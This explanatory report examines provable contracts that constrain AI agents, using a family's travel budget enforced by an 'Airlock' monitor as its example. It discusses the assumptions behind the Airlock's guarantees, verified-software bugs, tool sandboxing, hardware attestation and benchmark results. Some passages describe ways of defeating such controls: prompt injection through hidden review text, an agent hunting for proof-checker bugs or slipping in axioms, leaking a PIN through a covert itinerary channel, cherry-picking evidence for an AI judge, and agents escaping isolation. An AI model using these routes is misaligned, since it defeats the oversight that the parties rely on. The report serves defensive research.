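Neither method shows that the model will behave well. If the agency had trained the rating model to favour Hotel Belvedere, every inflated rating would come with a valid proof. Prompt injection would also leave the proof valid, because text that a stranger hides in a hotel review is part of the input *x*. The proof would correctly show that the model produced the stranger's preferred answer from that input.

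## What must be true outside the proof for the guarantee to hold?

The compliance theorem guarantees that the spending reported by the Airlock's tools never exceeds 2,000 euros, but the family cares about the money that leaves its account. Ciliberto and colleagues connect reported spending to actual spending with a second theorem, which needs two more assumptions.

### The world-safety theorem

Let *w* be the actual situation, such as the charges on the card and the rooms hotels are holding. Let *s* be the state the tools report, and write ρ(*w*, *s*) for "*s* is a true description of *w*". The description can be cautious, as when "at most 900 euros" describes an actual charge of 870 euros. Safe(*w*) means that the protection the parties wanted holds in *w*.

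*Fidelity* requires the records to stay true. If the situation is *w* and the records are *s* when an operation begins, and they have become *w*′ and *s*′ at some instant during it, then

if ρ(*w*, *s*), then ρ(*w*′, *s*′).

The control step must also start the contract only when the records are true. *Adequacy* requires that true records that satisfy the clauses mean a safe world:

if ρ(*w*, *s*) and *C*(*s*), then Safe(*w*).

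Under these assumptions and the four from the compliance theorem, the *world-safety theorem* states that Safe(*w*) holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. For the proof, the compliance theorem gives *C*(*s*) at every instant. The records are true at the start and every operation keeps them true, so ρ(*w*, *s*) also holds at every instant, and Safe(*w*) follows by adequacy.

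### A payment ledger

Ciliberto and colleagues show how this works for a budget. For each payment *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the amount reserved in the Airlock's records, *u*ⱼ the limit that the payment provider has set, and *a*ⱼ the amount charged so far. The records are true if, for every payment,

*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.

The clause caps the sum of the reservations at 2,000 euros. Adding up the inequalities shows that the actual charges can't exceed that either, which establishes adequacy. With some invented charges, the family's three nights might look like this:

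| Payment | Reserved | Provider's limit | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 900 euros | 900 euros | 870 euros |
| Night 2 | 500 euros | 500 euros | 500 euros |
| Night 3 | 500 euros | 500 euros | 0 euros |
| Total | 1,900 euros | 1,900 euros | 1,370 euros |

Fidelity depends on both the Airlock and the provider. The Airlock must record each reservation before it requests the payment, must never lower or delete a reservation, and must be the only party able to request payments. The provider must keep the charges for each payment, including fees, within that payment's limit.

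The order matters because a hotel can charge the card before any receipt arrives. If the Airlock recorded only receipts, Hotel Aurora could have charged 900 euros while the records still showed zero. The agent could then prove that a 1,200-euro room fits the budget and book it, and the family would owe 2,100 euros. For the same reason, the Airlock keeps a reservation even if the provider never replies.

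Engineers can prove that the Airlock's code follows these rules, but not that the provider will, since it is a company that neither party controls. If the provider lets charges exceed a limit by 5%, the Airlock has to record 945 euros for the 900-euro room.

Fidelity also depends on which fact is recorded. "The booking service confirmed this room on 3 May" stays true if the hotel later cancels, but "the hotel is holding this room" does not. The family needs the second statement, because the agency collects its 300 euros once the trip is booked and the visa granted. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a confirmation that the hotel undertakes to honour until an expiry date. The hotel could still break that commitment, because a signature can show that the confirmation is genuine but can't enforce it.

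### Where verified systems have failed

No one has yet reported how often these assumptions hold for AI agents, but there is evidence from other software with proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep shared data consistent across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs, and the researchers found 16 bugs:

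| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

They had searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment it ran in. One system, Verdi, relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and its server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Another, Chapar, relied on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi also let a client hide a second command inside an ordinary request, after which the server returned wrong values.

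One of the specification bugs was that the specification of the third system, IronFleet, did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. If a request were a payment, a system could meet such a specification and still pay twice.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern in CompCert, which translates C programs into machine instructions. None of the bugs found in it were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the instructions.

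A proof checked only by hand is weaker evidence than one checked by machine. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) cites EPaxos, which was published with a formal specification and a manual safety proof. Several years later, researchers found a safety bug in the protocol.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three research prototypes. They also looked mainly at the systems' own source code, so they may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. But the study suggests testing a system like the Airlock most heavily at the boundary. In these systems the boundary code was typically only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit the researchers built to test it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

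### The proof checker

A single error in the checker could invalidate the guarantee. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that got the checker to accept a proof of 0 = 1 could also "prove" that a 1,200-euro room fits a 1,100-euro budget. Developers of established proof assistants have occasionally found and fixed such errors.

Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made a verification tool accept incorrect programs. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and an operating system signal triggered the other. The researchers recommend designing verifiers to fail safely, which for the Airlock would mean refusing a call whenever the check doesn't finish normally.

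*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* says that someone is unlikely to hit a bug in the proof checker by accident, notice nothing wrong, and believe a false theorem. That is reassuring when honest engineers write the proofs, but less so when an agent does, because the agent may search for such a bug on purpose and can submit one proof after another.

Ciliberto and colleagues note that recent versions of Lean support the earlier remedy of running several checkers on the same proof. Rocq, another proof assistant, has a checker whose code comes with a proof of correctness. Using it for a Lean obligation would require translating the statement into Rocq and showing that the translation means the same thing.

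### The tool models

A tool model has to include every effect the tool can have, but developers usually learn about a tool from its description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as one that "writes content to a file". The tool does this, but it also reports each use and the size of the file to a metrics service, which may be a leak for a company with secret code.

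Their proposal is to find the effects by analysing the tool's code:

1. A program follows every path through the code and lists the effects it finds, such as writing a file or using the network. The analysis doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same answer each time.
2. The list can't show which file the tool will write, because the agent chooses that later. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small *sandbox*, which is code that checks the actual file or address against a policy just before the effect happens.
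3. A second analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every effect and that nothing in the tool can change the policy on its way to the sandbox.
4. When an agent requests the tool, software on the user's side compares the list with the policy for that call. It refuses the call or sends it on with settings for the sandboxes.

The design also needs attestation, so that the user knows the server is running the code that was analysed.

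Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three recorded programming sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one session, the agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project online. In the harmful version, the file contained a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy for all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
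| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six recordings are enough to show that the idea works, but too few to estimate how often it would fail. The researchers also supplied the right policy for each session, and finding that policy is itself a hard problem. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the same analysis would be less precise.

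The analysis also stops where a tool calls an outside service. For the travel contract, it could show that the booking tool contacts Hotel Aurora, but not that the hotel's computer adds a fee. Evidence of such effects has to come from the service, through its published rules, tests of its behaviour and a promise to take responsibility for failures.

### The monitor and the software under it

The Airlock must run exactly the call it checked. If a fault changed the amount from 500 to 5,000 euros after the check, the proof would still be valid for the original call, but it would not cover the call that ran.

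Timing can also break the guarantee. In the earlier example of cloud jobs that cost up to 10 euros a minute, the Airlock keeps 50 of the 1,000 euros in reserve for stopping them. If the bill is 930 euros, the Airlock can safely wait another minute. But if its computer then freezes for ten minutes, the bill can reach 1,030. To prevent this, the tool models must allow for the longest possible pause, or the jobs must run on a *lease*, which expires and stops them unless the Airlock keeps renewing it.

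The Airlock also relies on an operating system. One of the most thoroughly verified foundations is seL4, a *kernel*, the core of an operating system that controls memory and access. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 began, reported that seL4's C code was 8,830 lines long. At that size, seL4 comes far closer than the Honeywell system Anderson criticised to meeting his requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse.

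seL4's website describes machine-checked proofs that the kernel behaves exactly as specified and keeps programs apart. It also lists what they assume:

- the parts written in assembly code are correct;
- the code that starts the machine is correct;
- the description of the interface to the machine is accurate;
- the hardware works as described;
- devices don't misuse *direct memory access*, which lets a network card, for example, write to memory without going through the processor.

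A device that could use direct memory access to write anywhere in memory could overwrite the kernel, and no proof about the kernel's code would prevent that. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore requires the software that operates such a device to be verified, or a verified component to check its memory accesses. The 2013 proof about secrecy was stricter and required direct memory access to be switched off.

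This list has become shorter. The original report, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, at least at moderate optimisation levels. However, some properties are available only on certain platforms and configurations, according to seL4's page on the proofs. An Airlock on a different configuration would lack those properties.

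### Isolation of the agent

*Isolation* means that the agent can affect the protected money, documents and records only through calls that the Airlock runs. Suppose it has 1,900 euros of bookings but also finds the family's card number in an old email and has an open internet connection. It pays another 500 euros directly, so the real total is 2,400. At least one assumption of the world-safety theorem must then be false:

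- If the records still show 1,900 euros, they are wrong, and fidelity fails.
- If the records change to 2,400 but the model of the operation running at the time left this out, coverage fails.
- If the models do include direct payments by the agent, no operation is certain to keep the budget. The Airlock has to refuse every call, and even its own control step can't promise compliance.
- If 2,400 euros somehow satisfied the clauses, adequacy would fail.

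Isolation also has to protect a call that is already running. For example, if the agent could edit a file after the Airlock approved it for sending, the consulate might receive a version the proof didn't cover.

With isolation in place, engineers can study each tool without the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the engineers' conclusions about coverage and fidelity then apply to every agent.

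In practice, the agent runs in a container or virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or keys. It also has no network connection, except perhaps to the company that runs its AI model. That company receives everything the agent sends to the model, so if the family doesn't want the company to see their documents, the model has to run on a machine with suitable protections.

Isolation can fail in practice. In 2026, AI agents under test at more than one company reached outside systems that their isolation should have blocked.

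### Channels that no model includes

Even an isolated agent may be able to leak a secret. In 1973, Lampson described the *confinement problem*, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't send the data to its author. Blocking files and messages isn't enough. If another program can check whether a shared file is locked, the customer's borrowed program can lock the file to signal a 1 and unlock it to signal a 0. Lampson called such routes *covert channels* because nobody designed them for communication. He also noted that a program could hide information in an output its author is supposed to see, such as the customer's bill.

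The travel agent's bookings could serve the same purpose as the bill. In the earlier example, a choice of 40 hotels for each of three nights gives 64,000 possible itineraries. Suppose they all fit the budget, and the agent has learned the four-digit PIN of the family's card. There are only 10,000 such PINs, so the agent's developer and a dishonest booking company could agree in advance on a different itinerary for each. The agent could then reveal the PIN to the company by booking the matching trip, without violating any clause of the contract.

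A better tool model wouldn't solve this. The model already includes the bookings, but not the information that someone who knows the code can read from them. As with noninterference, the leak doesn't show in any single run. Anything an outsider can measure, such as reply time or machine load, could carry a signal, so no list of channels is sure to be complete.

The seL4 proofs have the same limit. *What the Proofs Assume* says the hardware model doesn't capture every channel, so the secrecy proof covers only the channels in the model. Trustworthy Systems adds that the proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

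The most reliable protection is to keep the secret from the agent, as the Airlock does with the passport. For secrets the agent needs to know, the Airlock can slow a leak, for example by sending messages only at fixed times, but it can't rule one out.

### Attested hardware

The family and the agency rely on attestation to know that the real Airlock is running. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment can tap the connection between its processor and memory. In some cases, they recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, a host could produce a valid report for the real Airlock while running a different program. Other attacks reported in 2025 and 2026 required only control of the host's software.

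Manufacturers can often block software attacks with an update, but they usually don't promise protection against physical ones. The host always has physical access, which weakens Ciliberto and colleagues' claim that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check the running code rather than who runs it. Until the hardware improves, the parties should choose a host that has no stake in the contract and would lose more than it could gain by cheating.

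### Combining the assumptions

The world-safety theorem has six assumptions: sound checking, coverage, correct start and control, correct execution, fidelity and adequacy. (Isolation and sound hardware help to make several of them true.) Suppose each is 99% likely to hold. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94, or about 94%.

The assumptions are probably not independent, because one fault can break several at once. For example, a flaw in the processor could affect the checker, the execution of calls and the records. Even so, if each of the six assumptions has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is no more than 6%, so the chance that all six hold is at least 94%. If they always failed together, it would be 99%.

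Shared faults are a bigger problem for backups than independent ones. If two checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting a certain false statement, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. If both developers misread the same rule, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. If 1,000 families use the same Airlock, a bug in it could also break all their contracts on the same day.

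The 99% figure is also only an illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Any estimate from ordinary use could be misleading if someone attacks the system, because an attacker who knows how to trigger a fault can make it occur every time, even if it almost never occurs by accident.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has a certain property, with evidence for each condition the argument relies on. Ciliberto and colleagues arrange it as a tree. The guarantee is at the top, the assumptions of the theorem are below it, and each of these splits into more specific conditions. The parties label each condition according to how they deal with it:

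- **Proved:** a mathematical argument establishes it from stated premises.
- **Assigned:** a named party undertakes to keep it true and answers for a failure.
- **Mitigated:** tests, checks or monitoring reduce the risk.
- **Accepted:** the parties know it may fail and go ahead anyway.

Part of a case for the family's trip might look like this:

| Condition | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Airlock records each reservation before asking for payment | Proved | A proof about its code, assuming that storage works |
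| Charges never exceed the provider's limit | Assigned | The payment provider's commitment, with evidence that it enforces limits |
| The booking service's replies match the requests | Mitigated | The Airlock compares the hotel, date and price |
| The clauses cover everything the family wants to protect | Accepted | Both parties have read them and agreed to proceed |

A condition can have more than one label. For instance, the provider may take responsibility for its limits while the Airlock also compares the charges with its records. A label doesn't make a condition true, since the provider may still break its commitment.

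The parties can also use the tree when something changes. If the payment provider gives another company access to the account, they can trace which conditions depended on the Airlock being the only one able to request payments, and review every contract that relies on those conditions. They can also reuse much of the work, because a payment tool's proofs and evidence can support many contracts, as long as each new contract keeps the same conditions and its other tools don't interfere with the payment records.

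Ciliberto and colleagues only illustrate such cases and do not complete one for a working service. A real case would need evidence from payment companies, hotels and hosts, and they may have little reason to provide it for one family's trip.

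## Can the contracts be written correctly and the proofs found in time?

Suppose the family's trip also needs a flight, and the contract's goal is a confirmed flight, a confirmed hotel and a granted visa. The agency's agent books a flight that lands on 3 June and a hotel for the nights of 10 to 12 June. The agent proves that it has met the goal, and the Airlock releases the 300-euro fee. Every call complies with the contract and every record is true, but the trip is useless. Ciliberto and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to show how an enforceable agreement can differ from the one its parties intended.

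This is a failure of adequacy. The previous section described adequacy for the clauses, and the goal needs it too. Let Goal(*s*) be the goal as the contract states it, and let Trip(*w*) mean that the family can actually take the trip. The parties need

if ρ(*w*, *s*) and Goal(*s*), then Trip(*w*),

where ρ(*w*, *s*) again means that the records *s* truly describe the situation *w*. The mismatched bookings satisfy the first part and not the second. Requiring the first hotel night to fall on the arrival date would rule them out, but a flight to Lisbon and a hotel in Lyon would still pass. Once somebody has defined Trip(*w*) precisely, a proof can establish the implication. No proof can establish that the definition covers everything the family wanted, because nobody has written that down in a formal language.

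### Why contracts are always incomplete

A *complete contract* specifies what should happen in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes such a contract for an AI system as one that perfectly matches the system's behaviour to its principal's objectives in all possible states of the world. It considers such a contract infeasible in practice, partly because real applications have too many possible outcomes to list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this argument in 2019, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept that it applies to their contracts.

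Contracts between people are incomplete too, yet most of them work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is because law and culture fill the gaps with implied terms. A human travel agent matches the dates without being told, because everyone in the trade knows that a trip requires it. If the agent didn't, a court would probably read the requirement into the agreement. A judge can also decide what the contract should mean after an event that nobody foresaw, such as an airline strike.

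A proof checker can't do any of this. It tests whether each step follows from the definitions the parties signed, so if those definitions don't connect the dates, a mismatch doesn't affect the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps the way people do. That would make useless trips less common, but the Airlock couldn't guarantee it, because its guarantee is designed not to rely on the agent. The family may still be able to sue the agency over the useless trip, so it makes sense to sign an ordinary contract alongside the provable one.

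Gaps between the clauses and the family's wishes also matter more when the other side is looking for them. A careless human might leave one by accident, but an agent that searches for the cheapest way to satisfy the clauses will tend to find them, because that is where it can save money.

### Errors in translation

Few families can write clauses in Lean, so a language model would probably have to translate their wishes. The closest measurements of how well this works come from software. A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do, usually as a condition on its output for each permitted input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications. Some came from existing collections, and language models wrote others from ordinary documentation or translated them between formal languages. A second model compared each translation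 with its source, to catch cheats such as replacing a difficult condition with "true".

The researchers then inspected by hand five randomly chosen solved tasks for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. These figures probably overstate the error rate for the whole collection, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so appear more often among solved tasks. The figures also combine translation from ordinary language with translation between formal languages. Still, roughly a quarter of the inspected tasks had a valid proof of something other than what the original author meant.

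Mistakes also occur in more careful work. IronFleet's specification, for example, lacked an "exactly once" requirement. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap with a small patch that switched off the code for removing duplicate requests. The damaged system still passed verification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass.

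### Finding a weak clause with a counterexample

Silva and colleagues built a tool that tests a specification by looking for a second program that satisfies it but gives a different answer. The tool works on Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier uses an SMT solver. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) mean that the specification accepts output *y* for input *x*. The specification is *strong* if it accepts exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if it accepts more than one for some input.

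One of their examples is a program that calculates how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero. The tool replaces the program with "return 0", and Dafny accepts the new version. The tool then finds an input for which the two versions give different answers. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. Anyone can confirm that the specification is weak by rerunning both programs, without trusting the tool.

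To show that a specification is strong, the tool asks Dafny to prove that

for all permitted *x* and all *y* and *y*′, if *Q*(*x*, *y*) and *Q*(*x*, *y*′), then *y* = *y*′.

Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. The tool settled 91% of the cases automatically. People had labelled one of the benchmarks by hand, and 20 of their 218 labels were wrong. In 19 of those 20 cases, they had called a weak specification strong. A reviewer who already knows what a program should do can easily overlook that the specification doesn't require it.

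The 85% figure doesn't carry over to contracts, because contracts are supposed to allow more than one outcome. "Spend at most 2,000 euros" permits thousands of different trips, so it would be weak by Silva and colleagues' definition. The family needs to know whether the contract permits a trip they would hate. Software can't determine that alone, but it can find trips they might hate and show them to the family.

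Ciliberto and colleagues propose *formalizer agents* for this job. A formalizer would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that comply but look wrong, such as the hotel booking that starts a week after the flight. The family would then say whether it would accept those outcomes. The same agent could help in a negotiation, where one side may propose a revision that is logically consistent but unexpectedly favourable to itself. Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest reviewed templates for common agreements, so that a family booking a trip starts with clauses that already connect dates and destinations. They haven't tested any of this. Templates seem the most promising part, because correcting a mistake in a template corrects it for every later user, although any undetected mistake will be repeated in every contract based on that template.

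### When code faithfully does the wrong thing

Smart contracts have already shown what can happen when a machine carries out a flawed agreement exactly as written. For example, a contract might hold many people's coins, let each person withdraw their own balance, and set that balance to zero only after sending the coins. The recipient can also be a program, and on some blockchains it runs as soon as the coins arrive. If it immediately makes another withdrawal, the recorded balance hasn't changed yet, so the contract pays again. An attacker with a balance of 10 coins who withdraws 50 times this way receives 500 coins, 490 of which belong to other people.

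Attackers have taken large sums through this flaw and others like it, even though the blockchain itself worked correctly. To recover the money, people usually have to rely on measures outside the code, such as negotiating with the attacker or agreeing to change the ledger.

An Airlock would stop this theft if a clause prohibited anyone from withdrawing more than they deposited, because the second payment would violate it. Checking that this clause is right is much easier than checking every line of the withdrawal program, which is an advantage of stating only what must hold. But somebody still has to think of the clause. Without it, the Airlock would accept a valid proof for each withdrawal and pay out just as the smart contract did.

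### Clauses that depend on an appointed judge

Some requirements have no useful formal definition, which is why the travel contract uses an AI model to rate hotels. The parties can check that the agreed model produced the rating from the agreed prompt and evidence, but not that the rating is accurate.

Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a hotel can write its description to get a favourable rating without being any better. The agent may also be able to influence the result by choosing the evidence. Asking again with the same evidence only returns the recorded rating, but a different selection of reviews counts as new evidence. Suppose a mediocre hotel has a 10% chance of reaching 7 with any given selection. If the results are independent, an agent that tries ten selections has a

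1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of getting at least one rating that allows the booking.

The contract can make this harder by fixing the evidence in advance, such as the 50 most recent reviews on a named website, and by allowing only one rating per hotel unless something specified has changed. Ciliberto and colleagues also recommend testing a proposed judge on borderline and deliberately misleading cases before signing. The contract could instead name a human judge, who wouldn't follow instructions hidden in a page's code but would take longer and might accept a bribe. All these measures make a judgment more predictable, but Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiments that test how well they work.

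It therefore helps to use AI judges only where a bad judgment does limited harm. An inflated hotel rating may spoil a holiday, but if the contract let an AI judge decide whether an address looks like a consulate, one manipulated answer could send the passport to a stranger.

### Agreements that harm other people

A contract can express exactly what both parties want and still be harmful. Suppose two hotels in a small town each charge 200 euros a night and have 50 guests, so each takes in 10,000 euros. If one cuts its price to 190 euros and attracts 80 guests, it takes in 15,200. So if the hotels secretly agree to keep prices high, each has a reason to break the agreement, which protects guests. But if their booking agents can set prices only through an Airlock, with a clause that no room may cost less than 200 euros, neither hotel can undercut the other.

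Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can sustain harmful coordination and make threats more convincing. A blackmailer who can bind an agent to publish stolen documents unless the victim pays makes a stronger threat than one who might change their mind. Courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements, but the compliance theorem doesn't require a contract to be lawful.

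They suggest that access to an Airlock could require approval or disclosure for certain contracts, and that its operator could restrict the available tools. Somebody would have to decide which contracts need approval, and inspecting the contracts would reduce the parties' privacy. Restrictions at one Airlock may also achieve little, because the software is open and the hotels could run their own copy. Better clauses can't solve this problem either, because the people harmed don't help write them.

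### Finding the proofs

Even a well-written contract is useless if the agent can't prove that its actions comply. No procedure can decide every obligation that Lean's logic can express. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if one exists. If none exists, it will search forever, and the agent has no general way to tell whether to keep waiting.

This matters less for a contract like the family's, where most obligations involve adding prices or looking up a recipient. Ciliberto and colleagues expect Lean's existing automation to handle these. They also want each tool to come with proved facts that agents can reuse. For example, if somebody has proved once that a booking never costs more than its stated cap *m*, the budget part of each new proof only has to show that

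amount already committed + *m* ≤ 2,000.

Harder clauses, such as keeping enough money for the remaining nights, may need a separate AI prover.

### What the vericoding figures measure

*Vericoding* means having an AI model write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025), Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (using the Verus verifier) and 27% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, obtained these figures by giving nine language models up to five attempts at most tasks and returning the error messages after each failure. A task counted as a success if at least one of the nine models solved it.

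| Language | Best single model | Its success rate | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The combined figure is a fair measure for an agent that can run nine provers, since it needs only one valid proof. An agent with a single model should expect the lower figure. Tegmark's statement that success at the easier task of verifying an existing program rose from 68% to 96% in a year compares one model's result with the combined result of several. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

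Dafny and Verus use SMT solvers to fill in many proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues think the success rate in Lean is low probably because the models' training focused more on mathematics than on programs. Some of the tasks also differed between languages. *AlgoVeri* removes that difference by giving models the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements, in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% of them in Dafny, the easiest of the three.

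These percentages don't estimate how often an agent could get a call through the Airlock. Proving an obligation is often simpler than vericoding, because the proof concerns one proposed call rather than every input to a program. But an obligation may also have to cover facts the agent can't see and changes that happen while it works.

### Results from 2026

Later results range from almost no tasks solved to all of them, and much of the difference seems to come from how the model is run. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran part of the vericoding benchmark in Lean with newer models but switched off their step-by-step reasoning. GLM 5.1 solved 4.3% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 0.9%. On the applied mathematics problems in *CAM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 11.7% with 32 independent attempts at each problem and 44% when it worked as an agent,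 using Lean's error messages to repair its proofs. The agent used about 2 million tokens per problem, compared with 0.26 to 0.70 million for the runs without an agent.

The Airlock also returns an error message after each rejected proof, so the relevant results are those for agents. In the best of these, reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of verified Rust programs. Lean's kernel checked all the proofs, and the median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Cheaper models also did well, and trying one of them first cut the cost of proving the whole benchmark to a third. The researchers verify code for customers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also say they don't yet know how well it carries over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications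 from scratch.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software-verification tasks. Proofs could use *axioms*, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof, and the benchmark allowed some that a stricter policy would forbid. Under the stricter policy, the number of tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 at its low-effort setting fell from 99 to 87. The lower figure is the better guide for a contract, because the Airlock must accept only the axioms that the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, an agent could add an axiom that a room fits the budget instead of proving it.

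### How much time an agent has

Three minutes and a dollar per proof would be acceptable for planning a holiday. If arranging the trip took 20 calls and each needed such a proof, the total would be an hour and 20 dollars. But three minutes is only the median for the VeriContest proofs, and difficult proofs can take much more work. In *Magenta* (2026), which proves answers to competition problems in Lean, one prover needed about 300 internal model calls to reach half of its final coverage, and up to 3,000 to solve everything.

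Some contracts leave much less time. In the earlier example of cloud jobs with a rising bill, the agent could prove that its storage purchase fitted the budget only if the purchase happened within two minutes. If the agent took three minutes to search for a proof, it could no longer prove that the purchase fitted, but it could buy less storage or wait until some jobs had finished. Lean's automation should be fast enough in this case, because the proof is only arithmetic. When an obligation is difficult and the situation changes quickly, an AI prover may not finish in time, even if it could eventually find a proof.

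### A missing proof and a wrong clause

If the agent can't find a proof, its call doesn't run. The family may lose a good room, or the contract may expire with only part of the trip booked. But the clauses still hold, and the Airlock can still return the escrow at the deadline. Somebody can also see that the agent keeps getting refused. A clause that is too strict has much the same effect.

If a contract clause is missing or too weak, the harmful call it should have blocked runs with a valid proof, and nothing unusual appears in the log. Better AI provers would leave fewer proofs missing, but they wouldn't prevent this. They might make it worse, because a more capable agent can find options that a weaker one would have missed and prove that they comply. Bursuc and colleagues inspected the Dafny solutions and found that models had correctly given trivial solutions wherever the specification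 was weak enough to allow them.

Provers can help with the parts of a contract that are already formal. They can check that a set of clauses implies a stated protection, or search for an outcome that satisfies the clauses but violates the protection. In the example at the start of this section, such a search could find the hotel booked for the wrong week, but only if somebody had defined what counts as a usable trip. Otherwise, a person would have to notice the problem in the bookings.

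Progress on proofs has been faster and easier to measure than progress on clauses. A benchmark can score a proof automatically because it supplies the statement to prove, but scoring a clause requires knowing what the clause was meant to say. Ciliberto and colleagues say a practical evaluation should test both, using examples that formally comply with a clause but miss its purpose. It should also report completed tasks and refused calls alongside violations, since an Airlock that refused every call would have no violations.

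## Could provable contracts govern hardware, the physical world and far more capable AI?

The Airlock checks payments and documents. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks inside chips, drones and laboratory machines. They want those checks to hold even against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect will eventually surpass the best human experts.

### Hardware that runs only what its contract allows

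*Provably compliant hardware* is a device governed by a provable contract. A compliant GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification. As in proof-carrying code, it would need to check each program only once.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several rules for such chips:

- **Expiry:** a program stops working after a set date.
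- **Location:** the chip works only in permitted places.
- **Token supply:** the chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator can slow an AI system down or stop it by withholding them.

Suppose each token carries the regulator's signature and is valid for one hour. The chip's contract is then

for every time *t*, if the chip runs at *t*, it holds a token valid at *t*.

If the regulator stops issuing tokens, every compliant chip stops within an hour. This contract needs no definition of harm because it refers only to a signature and a clock. An attacker might still feed the chip a false time or location, so Tegmark and Omohundro list sensors with provably valid readings among the problems to solve. They also want chips that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. Today's attested hardware falls well short of this.

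They also ask whether least privilege could be a formal specification that hardware enforces. Hardware can easily require every access to be in *L*, a list of the resources a program may use. But, as with Progent's policies, proving that *L* contains only what the program needs requires a formal description of the program's purpose.

### Contracts that govern other contracts

A *provable meta-contract* sets formal conditions for creating or changing other contracts. It might define a voting procedure for updating a contract, or require contracts to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values.

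Take an invented example. A DNA synthesis machine has a contract *C* with a list of forbidden sequences, *F*(*C*). The meta-contract allows a new contract *C*′ only if four of five named safety officers sign it and

*F*(*C*) ⊆ *F*(*C*′).

The officers can add sequences to the list but never remove one. This protects the list from an AI that bribes or deceives the officers, but it also means nobody can remove a harmless sequence added by mistake.

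Meta-contracts could also help stop the two hotels that use an Airlock to fix prices. If no chip would run an Airlock that allowed price-fixing, the hotels couldn't get around the ban by running their own copy. But somebody would have to define price-fixing formally, and "basic human values" would be harder still to define. Another contract above the meta-contract wouldn't help, because whoever wrote it would face the same difficulty.

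### Checks at every stage of an attack

Tegmark and Omohundro apply their programme to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and spreads its message through social media bots. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage.

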